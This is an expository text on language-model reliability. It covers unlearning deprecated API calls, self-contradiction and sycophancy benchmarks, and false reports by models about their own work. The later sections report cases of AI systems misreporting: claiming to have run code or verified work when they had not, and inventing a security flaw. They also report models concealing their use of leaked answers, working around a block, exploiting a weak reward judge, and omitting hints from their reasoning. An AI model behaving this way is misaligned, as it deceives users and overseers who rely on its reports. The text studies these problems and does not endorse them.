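Editing assumes that an outdated call has one right replacement, but in code there are often several. For example, a program that checks whether an object has reached its goal could measure the distance with `torch.linalg.norm` instead of the deprecated `torch.norm`, or it could compare each coordinate with `torch.isclose`. Unlearning methods therefore train a model to stop producing the old call and leave it more freedom in what it writes instead.

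The drawback is that a model can avoid the old call by writing something useless. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, tried to prevent this with a method called CURE, published in June. It adds a second term to an ordinary unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CURE}}=\mathcal L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}},$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log p(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}\right).$$

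Here $y^-$ is a completion with the old call, $y^+$ is one with the new call, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a completion. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The contrast term compares the average log-probability per token of $y^+$ and $y^-$. If these averages are −1.0 for the new call and −0.5 for the old one, the term is 0.97. If training moves them to −0.4 and −3.0, it falls to 0.07. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments.

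One option for the unlearning term was PROD, which takes the probability away from the old call's tokens and shares it among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. The 3-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 changed as follows on the code used for unlearning.

| Training | Old call | Recommended new call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7% | 35% |
| PROD alone | 12% | 19% | 70% |
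| CURE with PROD | 4% | 52% | 44% |

So PROD alone mostly replaced the old call with something other than the recommended one, and adding the contrast term corrected much of this. These figures come from the training examples. Tran and colleagues also tested the models on held-out code, and the models used recommended calls more often there too. But all of that code came from programs that already used the new functions, where the original models wrote the old call only 5 to 11% of the time. The test doesn't cover old projects, where stale calls are most common.

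With CURE and PROD, the four models lost between 1.4 and 2.8 points on HumanEval, which Tran and colleagues describe as minor damage to general ability. But StarCoder2 fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, about a sixth of its score, which seems a large loss for correcting some function names.

In the broadest comparison so far, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, applied eight unlearning methods to three models with up to 3 billion parameters. They kept only prompts for which a model wrote the deprecated call at least once in five tries, so that there was something to unlearn. They did best overall with gradient difference, whose objective is roughly

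$$\min_{\theta}\;\big[\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)-\log p_\theta(y^r \mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y^r$ is a completion without the old call. For each prompt, the researchers took the call that appeared most often among the model's own acceptable answers. Training thus pushes down the stale answer and holds up something the model would have written anyway.

The next table gives averages over the three models. The first two result columns are for code that the researchers left out of training.

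| Method | Old call | Recommended new call | Same call as before in unrelated code | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 17% | – | 47% |
| Gradient difference | 4% | 23% | 86% | 47% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 14% | 24% | 93% | 48% |
| Random labels | under 1% | under 1% | 49% | 6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | under 1% | 66% | 48% | 4% |

Negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of the old completion relative to the original model, did the least damage but left many of the old calls in place. Training on random labels removed the old calls by nearly destroying the model. In the example with the object and its goal, four of the model's five completions after this training were empty. Gradient difference was a reasonable compromise, but it still changed the call in about one in seven unrelated completions, and in nearly one in four for DeepSeek-Coder.

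AdaLoRA-L's HumanEval scores fell by about 90% on average in this retest, which conflicts with the earlier claim that the method leaves general ability intact. Three of AdaLoRA-L's developers co-wrote the retest, so hostility to the method is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues point to the scale of the editing. Changes that do little harm one at a time may add up when a developer makes thousands of them, as maintaining a real model would require.

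The three studies mostly checked which function name appeared, and none ran the completed programs to see whether the new calls worked. Ashik and colleagues used a stronger test, and many of the failures they found were in programs that had the right function but the wrong parameters, which a check of function names would miss.

### Why each release needs another edit

All three studies started from the same 145 pairs of old and new functions, which Wang and colleagues compiled for their 2024 study. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that covering more functions would mean collecting new pairs by hand. Each time a library deprecates something, someone has to add it to the list, gather examples, train the model and check for damage. Gradient difference took about eight hours on one graphics processor, for models far smaller than the ones most people use. When the model's developer releases a new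 version, the whole process starts again, because the change exists only in the old weights.

Old calls may also be harder to unlearn when the function was deprecated after the model's training data ended. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still wrote the old call 16% of the time for these functions, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder the rates were 12% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data already contained some evidence of the earlier changes, while the later ones contradict everything the model had learned. The later groups contained only three and seven functions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

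An edit also applies to everyone who uses the model, but projects need different library versions. A model trained to avoid `torch.lstsq` may write `torch.linalg.lstsq` for a project whose older PyTorch doesn't have it. Documentation in the context can match each project's installed version, and users of commercial models can supply it even though they can't edit the weights.

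## How models contradict themselves

A model tends to give the same outdated function call each time someone repeats the question, but many other errors are less stable. A model may give different years for the same event on different days, or begin an answer with "yes" and then list reasons that support "no".

When two claims contradict each other, even a reader who doesn't know the subject can tell that at least one is false. Some methods for detecting confabulation rely on this. But many pairs of statements that look contradictory can both be true.

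### A strict test for contradiction

In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an answer as contradictory only when it makes two incompatible claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, and leaves the conflict unresolved. They wrote this rule for single answers, but it also works for claims in separate answers.

The conditions matter because many facts hold only in some circumstances. A function can exist in one version of a library but not in the next. Rules can also differ between the four nations of the UK, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) that several chatbots presented one nation's rule as if it applied in all four. If a chatbot gives the English rule in one answer and the Scottish rule in another, both may be correct, and the fault is that neither answer names the nation.

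The test also excludes corrections. Suppose a model names Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District in Belize, then corrects the answer to Punta Gorda. The text contains both claims, but the model has withdrawn the first.

A model can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a user objects to "Punta Gorda" without giving any new information, and the model apologises and switches to "Belmopan". This is not a contradiction under the strict test, because only one claim still stands. But an honest correction has some basis, such as a source, a clarified question or a recalculation. Without one, the model would probably answer "Punta Gorda" again in a fresh conversation, contradicting the answer it switched to.

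### Different answers to the same question

Because of sampling, a model with no clear favourite will give different answers to the same question. If it gives the possible answers probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then two independent attempts disagree with probability

$$D = 1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

If a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance $D$ that two independent samples disagree is 54%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces it to 35%. At a temperature of 0 the disagreement should disappear, but if the most likely answer is wrong, the model would still give it.

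Disagreement also sets a minimum error rate. When a question has only one right answer, each disagreeing pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least $D/2$ of all answers are wrong, or 27% in the example. The actual error rate is 40% if the most common answer is right and 70% or 90% if one of the others is.

Niels Mündler and colleagues made an early measurement of how often models contradict themselves in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023). They had models write descriptions of people, places and other subjects. For each sentence, the model wrote an alternative from the same preceding text, and the researchers checked whether the two conflicted. For ChatGPT, 17.7% of sentences had a contradictory alternative. The researchers couldn't resolve about a third of these contradictions using online text, so comparing the two versions exposed errors that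 a web search would have missed.

Current models are much more consistent, at least on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 simple prompts, in 136 families of four, that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Within a family, the wording, objects or layout change but the task stays the same. A model answers each prompt four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

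The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.8% of families. Faisal (2026) reports scores for individual models in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

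If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass about 70% of families, since $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$. It passed many more than that, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families where it fails often.

A family can fail without containing a contradiction. The model may give the same wrong answer to one prompt all four times, and that answer doesn't conflict with its answers to the other three prompts because each prompt covers something different. But a family always fails if the model gives two incompatible answers to the same prompt, so for Astra, such contradictions can affect at most about 8% of the families in a typical round.

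The rate should be lower still for ordinary questions of this kind, because DeepMind chose prompts that models find hard. It kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, human raters got 90.8% of the prompts right on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' scores.

Reasoning before answering helps with some of these prompts. When a model works through a puzzle in small, easy steps, different attempts tend to reach the same result. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning brought much larger gains on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. Misjudged positions, miscounted objects and other errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).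 Longer reasoning probably doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. It should also do little for a birthday the model never learned, since the model can't deduce the date.

Full Fact tested leading chatbots on questions closer to what the public asks. Its staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

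Many of the answers were accurate, and the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one of these, a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Outdated information was a more common problem. A difference between answers given on different days is harder to interpret than a difference between two samples taken a minute apart, because the company may have updated the chatbot or the chatbot may have found a different web page.

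### Contradictions within one answer

A model's own earlier words affect what it writes next. If an answer begins with "No", the most probable continuation is a reason for "no", because answers in the training text usually follow that pattern. The model may then invent a reason to support the "no".

Muru Zhang and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions for each of three tasks: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given university, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Each question takes several steps to solve, but the models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before doing any of those steps.

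In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave a factorisation that included 13. When asked separately whether 9,677 is divisible by 13, it correctly answered no. When shown their own false justifications in new conversations, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%. So the models could often have avoided the false claim, and made it only because it supported an answer they had already given. Asking them to think step by step before answering sharply reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

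A model can also contradict itself within a single answer. In September 2025, people noticed this when they asked chatbots to show the seahorse emoji. The Unicode standard, which defines emoji, has never included one. Several leading models answered that it existed and printed a fish or a horse, then rejected that picture and tried another, sometimes for dozens of lines.

In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, the programmer Theia Vogel (2025) translated the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B into tokens at each layer to see what the model was about to write. The middle layers seemed to combine "seahorse" with "emoji", just as they combine "fish" with "emoji" for the fish emoji. But there is no seahorse emoji. The last step can only produce an available token, and the closest ones were for other animals. The model could react to the mistake only after the wrong emoji was part of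 its context.

Vogel suggests that models first answer "yes" because their training text reflects many people's false memory of a seahorse emoji, or because they generalise from other sea animals. This explanation is based on one open model and is hard to confirm for commercial ones. By the strict test, a model that ends by answering that there is no seahorse emoji has corrected itself. A model that answers that the emoji exists and ends with a horse has made two false claims, which needn't contradict each other.

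Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often newer models leave such conflicts unresolved. They tested 25 models on 2,415 prompts with images, once with a separate thinking stage before the answer and once without. An AI judge then checked the final answers for contradictions. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Contradictions without thinking | Contradictions with thinking |
|---|---|---|
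| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 26.9% | 34.5% |

Thinking before answering lowered the rate of self-contradiction in most of the models but raised it in three, including the smallest. The models that improved probably did so partly because they had worked out the problem before committing to an answer. But the judge read only the final answer, so it didn't count false starts in the thinking stage. Some of the contradictions may have moved there, where users don't see them.

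These rates are rough. The researchers chose prompts to provoke failures, so contradictions are probably rarer in ordinary use. On a separate set of answers, human annotators confirmed only about half of the contradictions the judge had flagged. The judge also put contradictions inside stray reasoning in a separate category. Stray reasoning was much more common without thinking, so the rates in that column may be too low.

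Training a model to reach the right answer doesn't necessarily stop it from contradicting itself along the way. Two small Qwen models trained with rewards for correct answers alone became more accurate, but their contradiction rates also rose, from 13.0% to 13.8% in the smaller model and from 9.7% to 9.9% in the larger. With small penalties added for contradictions and other faults in the writing, the rate fell to 11.0% in the smaller model but rose to 10.9% in the larger.

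### Incompatible answers to related questions

A person who knows that Ann is older than Bob can usually tell that Bob is younger than Ann. For a language model, these are two different pieces of text, and learning to predict one doesn't guarantee that it can predict the other. Different wordings can draw on different associations, and pretraining doesn't directly reward the model for keeping its answers consistent across them.

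Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) showed an extreme form of this in *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. Training on text that mentions Cruise before his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, makes a model more likely to produce her name after his, but has little effect on whether it produces his name after hers. A model that names Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother but can't answer the reversed question has only a gap in recall. It contradicts itself if it says someone else is her only son.

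A model can also contradict itself when it checks an answer it has given. Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Across their tasks, GPT-4's answers agreed with its own verdicts only 76% of the time.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (June 2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to many small questions are consistent with each other. They gave 12 models sets of items, such as 20 events or 20 American cities, and asked about each pair in both orders. If a model answers that A came before B, B before C, and C before A, no timeline can fit all three answers.

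The researchers arranged each model's answers into an order that most of them fitted, then counted the answers that went against it. With $N$ items, the inconsistency score is

$$I=\frac{\text{answers that go against the order}}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

For 20 items there are 380 questions, and the denominator is the 190 pairs of items. A model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%. The method finds a good order but not always the best one, so the true minimum may be somewhat lower than the score.

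Here are the scores of five models on three sets of 20 items that they had to place in time.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.4% | 18.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

GPT-4o's 4.2% corresponds to 8 of its 380 answers. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. Reasoning cut R1's inconsistency by roughly half to three quarters relative to V3. But o4-mini, which also reasons, did worse than GPT-4o. It may have memorized fewer dates, which reasoning can't supply.

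Reasoning helped more reliably when the prompt contained the necessary facts. In one test, the researchers invented a map, described each point's position relative to the previous one, and asked how all the points were positioned relative to each other. They scored the answers against the map. On both the east-west and north-south axes, GPT-4o got about 72% of the relations wrong and DeepSeek-R1 about 26%, while o4-mini got none wrong on the east-west axis and 3% on the north-south axis.

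Every model made errors on a family tree with 11 people. The prompt gave ten relationships, from which the rest could be deduced. The error rate was 13.7% for GPT-4o, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.0% for o4-mini. In one case, R1 described the same person as both the great-grandfather of one relative and the grandmother of another.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model reversed every comparison on a map of the United States, putting California east of New York, its answers would still agree with each other. Lin, Tao and colleagues give the more absurd example of a coherent world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. They therefore treat agreement with reality as a separate requirement.

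Errors can be just as consistent as correct answers. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated their prompts, some invented package names kept recurring. Repeated answers all come from the same weights, so they aren't independent evidence. Agreement among them shows only that the model has a strong tendency to give that answer. The tendency may come from knowledge, a popular misconception or an outdated manual.

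The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. A higher score on Humanity's First Exam doesn't show whether they would, because its related prompts have independent answers.

### Changing position during a conversation

In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in its context. If one is false, a continuation consistent with it can become more probable than the truth, which is snowballing spread over several turns. Henry, the patient with brain damage, did something similar when he said his children were adopted. In HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark of longer conversations, how often models make things up depends partly on how far the conversation has gone.

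The user's messages can also make a model's answers less accurate. Post-training favours responses that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree sycophancy. It may share a mechanism with other errors, since Gao and colleagues found neurons linked to both.

The University of Arizona's 2026 study tested seven models in long conversations, some with repeated false statements and others with increasingly argumentative prompts. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm a false statement after it was repeated, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven gave in more readily on obscure topics. This fits the *Seinfeld* tests, in which a model made mistakes mainly where it remembered the correct version poorly.

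Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, which the researchers named "reverberation". Marvin Slepian, a cardiologist and the study's senior author, warned that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision might act or not depending on when they asked. Reverberation is a contradiction even by the strict test if the model doesn't acknowledge the change.

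The study also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors when given a second chance. This does not necessarily show good judgement, because a model that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would also correct many errors. To tell good judgement from compliance, a test has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones and compare how often the model changes each.

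In a study they presented in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London researchers asked 15 models factual questions about climate and repeatedly disputed their correct answers. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports that all 15 eventually accepted false claims. This doesn't mean every model changed every answer, as Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) points out. Challenging a model until it gives in shows that it can happen, but the number of challenges it takes would be more useful to someone who objects only once or twice.

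The evidence that reasoning makes models firmer is weak. A model that reasons can recheck its answer before it replies, but the user's objection is already in its context when the reasoning starts. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven that the University of Arizona tested, ranked as the most persuadable, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably tell whether it agreed. All seven models are now old.

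## False reports about the model's own work and reasoning

A language model can also make false statements about its own work. It may write that it ran a test it never ran, or describe a calculation method it didn't use. People tend to trust such statements because a colleague who has just finished a job normally knows what they did.

To run a program, a coding agent's model writes a command in a fixed format. The surrounding software executes the command, adds the output to the context and logs both the command and the output. At the end, the model writes a report, predicting it token by token like any other text. If the context contains a test's output, the most probable report usually agrees with it. But reports on programming work often contain a sentence such as "all tests pass", so that sentence can be fairly probable even when the log shows that no test was run.

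Part of the record may also be missing from the context, as may have happened when Claude invented a quotation from Lu's project notes. The network's internal calculations leave no text unless the model writes them out.

### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so (*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*). Sometimes it claimed to have run the code on its own laptop. One user asked for a random prime number about 155 digits long. o3 gave a number and claimed to have checked it in Python, but the number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error and claimed that the real prime was lost.

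Transluce saw this behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so it looked for causes in how OpenAI trains and runs them. One possible cause is that a model that learned to report the results of code keeps doing so when it can't run code. In the system card for o3, the document of test results published with the model, OpenAI describes o3 as using Python, web browsing and other tools while it reasons. Another possible cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer, which gives the model no credit for writing that it can't do the task.

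Transluce's last suggestion is that o3 made up its account because it could no longer read its chain of thought, the reasoning that such a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's software removed this reasoning from the context after each turn, so when the user asked how o3 had found the number, o3 could only predict a plausible story. All of these suggestions are hypotheses, because Transluce couldn't see how OpenAI had trained the model. The missing tool probably doesn't fully explain o3's fabrications, because users of the released version, which had its tools, also complained about them. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of these users, Peter Wildeford, who found that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts".

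Models released a year later still sometimes invent the output of missing tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test with 500 prompts that asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it the tools to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8. On another 500 prompts, which referred to an attachment or an earlier conversation that didn't exist, the figures were 82% for Mythos 5 and 91% for Opus 4.8.

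Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, at least for missing tools, because Anthropic built that test set from prompts an earlier Claude model had failed.

### False reports in 886 working sessions

The same system card gives figures for everyday work. Anthropic sampled 886 sessions in which people at the company had used a nearly finished version of Mythos 5, then had Claude search the transcripts for clear faults that seemed fixable and for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic grouped similar problems and published the sizes of five groups, each with an example.

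| Problem | Cases | Share of 886 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

Guesses, unfinished work and invented details together account for 60 cases, or about 7% of the sessions if each case came from a different one. The true rate could well be higher, because the screening counted only clear problems and a false report is hard to recognise in a transcript if nobody in the session discovered it. But some of Claude's flags may have been wrong, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often they were right. The share of individual statements that were false must be much smaller than 7%, because a single session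 can run to hundreds of turns.

One of the three invented details was a security flaw. A user was looking for bugs in a new feature for storing credentials, such as the secret tokens a program uses to log in to a service, and Claude was helping write up the findings. Claude suspected that the feature had a problem when two stores held a token with the same name. It created a test session to investigate but did nothing in it.

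Claude's report nevertheless presented the flaw as established. According to the report, it was "indeterminate" which of the two tokens a program would receive, so one customer's requests could go out with another customer's credentials. Sixty turns later, the user asked whether there was any proof. Claude looked up the test session and found that it contained no events. It then wrote that "indeterminate" had implied "*we observed nondeterminism*, when the truth is *we never looked*".

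The suspicion was reasonable, and nobody had shown that it was wrong. The report was false because it implied that a test supported the suspicion. By Bortolotti's definition, the claim would have been a confabulation even if the flaw had turned out to be real.

By September 2026 such false reports had become rarer, at least in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one AI model played the user and another scored the result. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of having finished a task than earlier models did, and it misreported the contents of files, tool output and users' messages less often.

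Anthropic also searched its training runs for episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by all the models, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Rates for the other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.1. These rates can't be compared with the 1.8% in the table, because the search flagged only clear-cut cases and training tasks differ from office work.

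Anthropic says the main problems with Mythos 5.1 in internal use were still that the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. The company published no new counts from real use.

### Explanations of the model's reasoning

Researchers can check a log to see whether a model ran a test, but no log records how it added two numbers, so they have to look inside the network to find out.

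Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, using the same feature maps they used to study its refusals. The model followed two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was somewhere in the nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, from the memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

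The training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1 but presumably none of the method the model developed for itself. So the model learned to explain addition differently from how it adds. The shoppers in Bortolotti's stocking example likewise gave the usual reason for choosing stockings because they couldn't observe the real cause of their choice.

A model's written reasoning is a better guide than an explanation after the fact, because the model produces it before the answer and can use it, but it can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic put hints to the answer in test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. On average, the models mentioned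 hints less often on harder questions, where an accurate account would be most useful. The researchers also trained Claude on harder tasks, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and so report its reasoning more fully. This helped at first, but the gains levelled off while most hints still went unmentioned.

Models are sometimes right about their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal representation of a concept to a Claude model's hidden states, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injected concept when there was none, so the correct reports weren't lucky guesses.

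Another of Lindsey's experiments tested reports about past actions more directly. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the representation of "bread" to the hidden states from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The model seems to have actually checked the word against its earlier internal state, but it invented the reason, since it had never chosen the word.

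Self-reports can therefore depend on what happened inside the model, but so far only in some cases and for simple questions. Someone who asks a model why it gave an answer cannot tell whether its explanation is one of those cases.

### When a false report is a lie

In late 2025, four Claude models in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of them contained "factual errors, hallucinations, or possibly lies, depending on what you think counts". The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

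Whether a false report is a lie depends on whether the model had the information that it was false, which a log can't show. The log shows that the credentials test was empty, but not whether anything in the model registered this when it wrote the report. Anthropic labels the contradictions it found in training "lying about its own work", but the search only compared reports with actions, so some of those cases may have been confabulations.

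Asking the model afterwards doesn't establish the cause of the error either. Chatbots often apologise whatever the cause, and Claude's remark that the word "indeterminate" had done "dishonest work" is also predicted text.

The chain of thought is stronger evidence of why a model makes a false claim. Halstead and Westover argue that when an ordinary model claims to have done something beyond its abilities, the cause could be hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deliberate deception. A reasoning model's written reasoning may reveal which. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini difficult requests, such as working out the result of a program by following its steps exactly, and report that its reasoning frequently showed an intention to deceive. In MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert that the moon landing was faked. It knew the claim was false,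 since it said so in its reasoning, where it also judged the requested answer to be "low-harm".

Reasoning that mentions the deception is good evidence of it, but the lack of a mention doesn't rule deception out, because the model may have omitted it, as the models did with the hints.

Researchers can also look for a model's knowledge in its hidden states. Anthropic does this with a natural language autoencoder, which translates a hidden state into a short text description. In one chat, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It had no way to run code, but it wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". At those words, the autoencoder's descriptions included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In a similar case, Mythos 5 described in detail an image that someone had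 replaced with an empty placeholder.

If the descriptions are accurate, both models had the relevant information and asserted the opposite. But Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, which may not affect what the model writes. The published cases also come from transcripts that Anthropic selected as concerning, so they don't show what share of false reports are of this kind.

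Experiments can help distinguish concealment from confabulation by changing the model's reasons for hiding something. Anthropic gave its models problems on internal systems where the answers sometimes leaked, and examined what the models reported after seeing a leak. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention it in its explanation. The label should have had much less effect on a model that had merely lost track of where its answer came from. The result therefore looks more like concealment than confabulation, although the label may also have changed the output in other ways. When the researchers asked directly in a follow-up message whether the models had seen leaked information, the models acknowledged it in the vast majority of cases.

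### Checking reports against the log

The quickest remedy for a user is to check the log instead of relying on the model's report. If a model writes that the tests pass, the log should contain a command that ran them after the last code change, along with its output. Under Lu's rule, a user checks quotations the same way, by looking for the step where the agent opened the file. A program can do much of this checking, and Anthropic's search of its training runs shows that a model can do it on a large scale.

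Such a check would have caught a false claim in another of the 886 sessions. Claude had edited a workflow that produced a revenue report and wrote that the workflow was "verified end-to-end". It had checked the workflow's structure and permissions but had never run it, and the workflow failed the first time the user ran it.

In the session that Anthropic chose to illustrate the largest group, Claude was watching for problems after a software release and reported "no error signal at all". It had run a search that found nothing, but the search covered only one type of error, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. When the incident came to light, Claude also underestimated its size by a factor of about 20. A check for whether Claude had searched would have approved the report, because it would not have tested whether the search covered the right errors.

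A model's summary of its work is a poor substitute for the log. Anthropic tested this by giving models transcripts of coding work with failed tests or missing features and asking what had been done, sometimes adding that the work looked great. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 left them out much less often. These results come from transcripts that Anthropic chose because they had led another model to mislead its user.

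### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own failings separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial of this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

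During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained and gets more for reporting the cheating. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the culprit can collect the reward for turning itself in.

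In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. The third sentence is marked 12 but has 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them.

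A model could learn to write confessions that score well with the judge even if they are false. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak, easily fooled judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which scored higher while becoming less accurate. But its confessions became more honest, and by the end it confessed almost every time it had broken an instruction. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account, backed by evidence from the conversation, is easier to write than a coherent false one. The trial was small, and the explanation may not hold for a model that is much better at inventing coherent stories.

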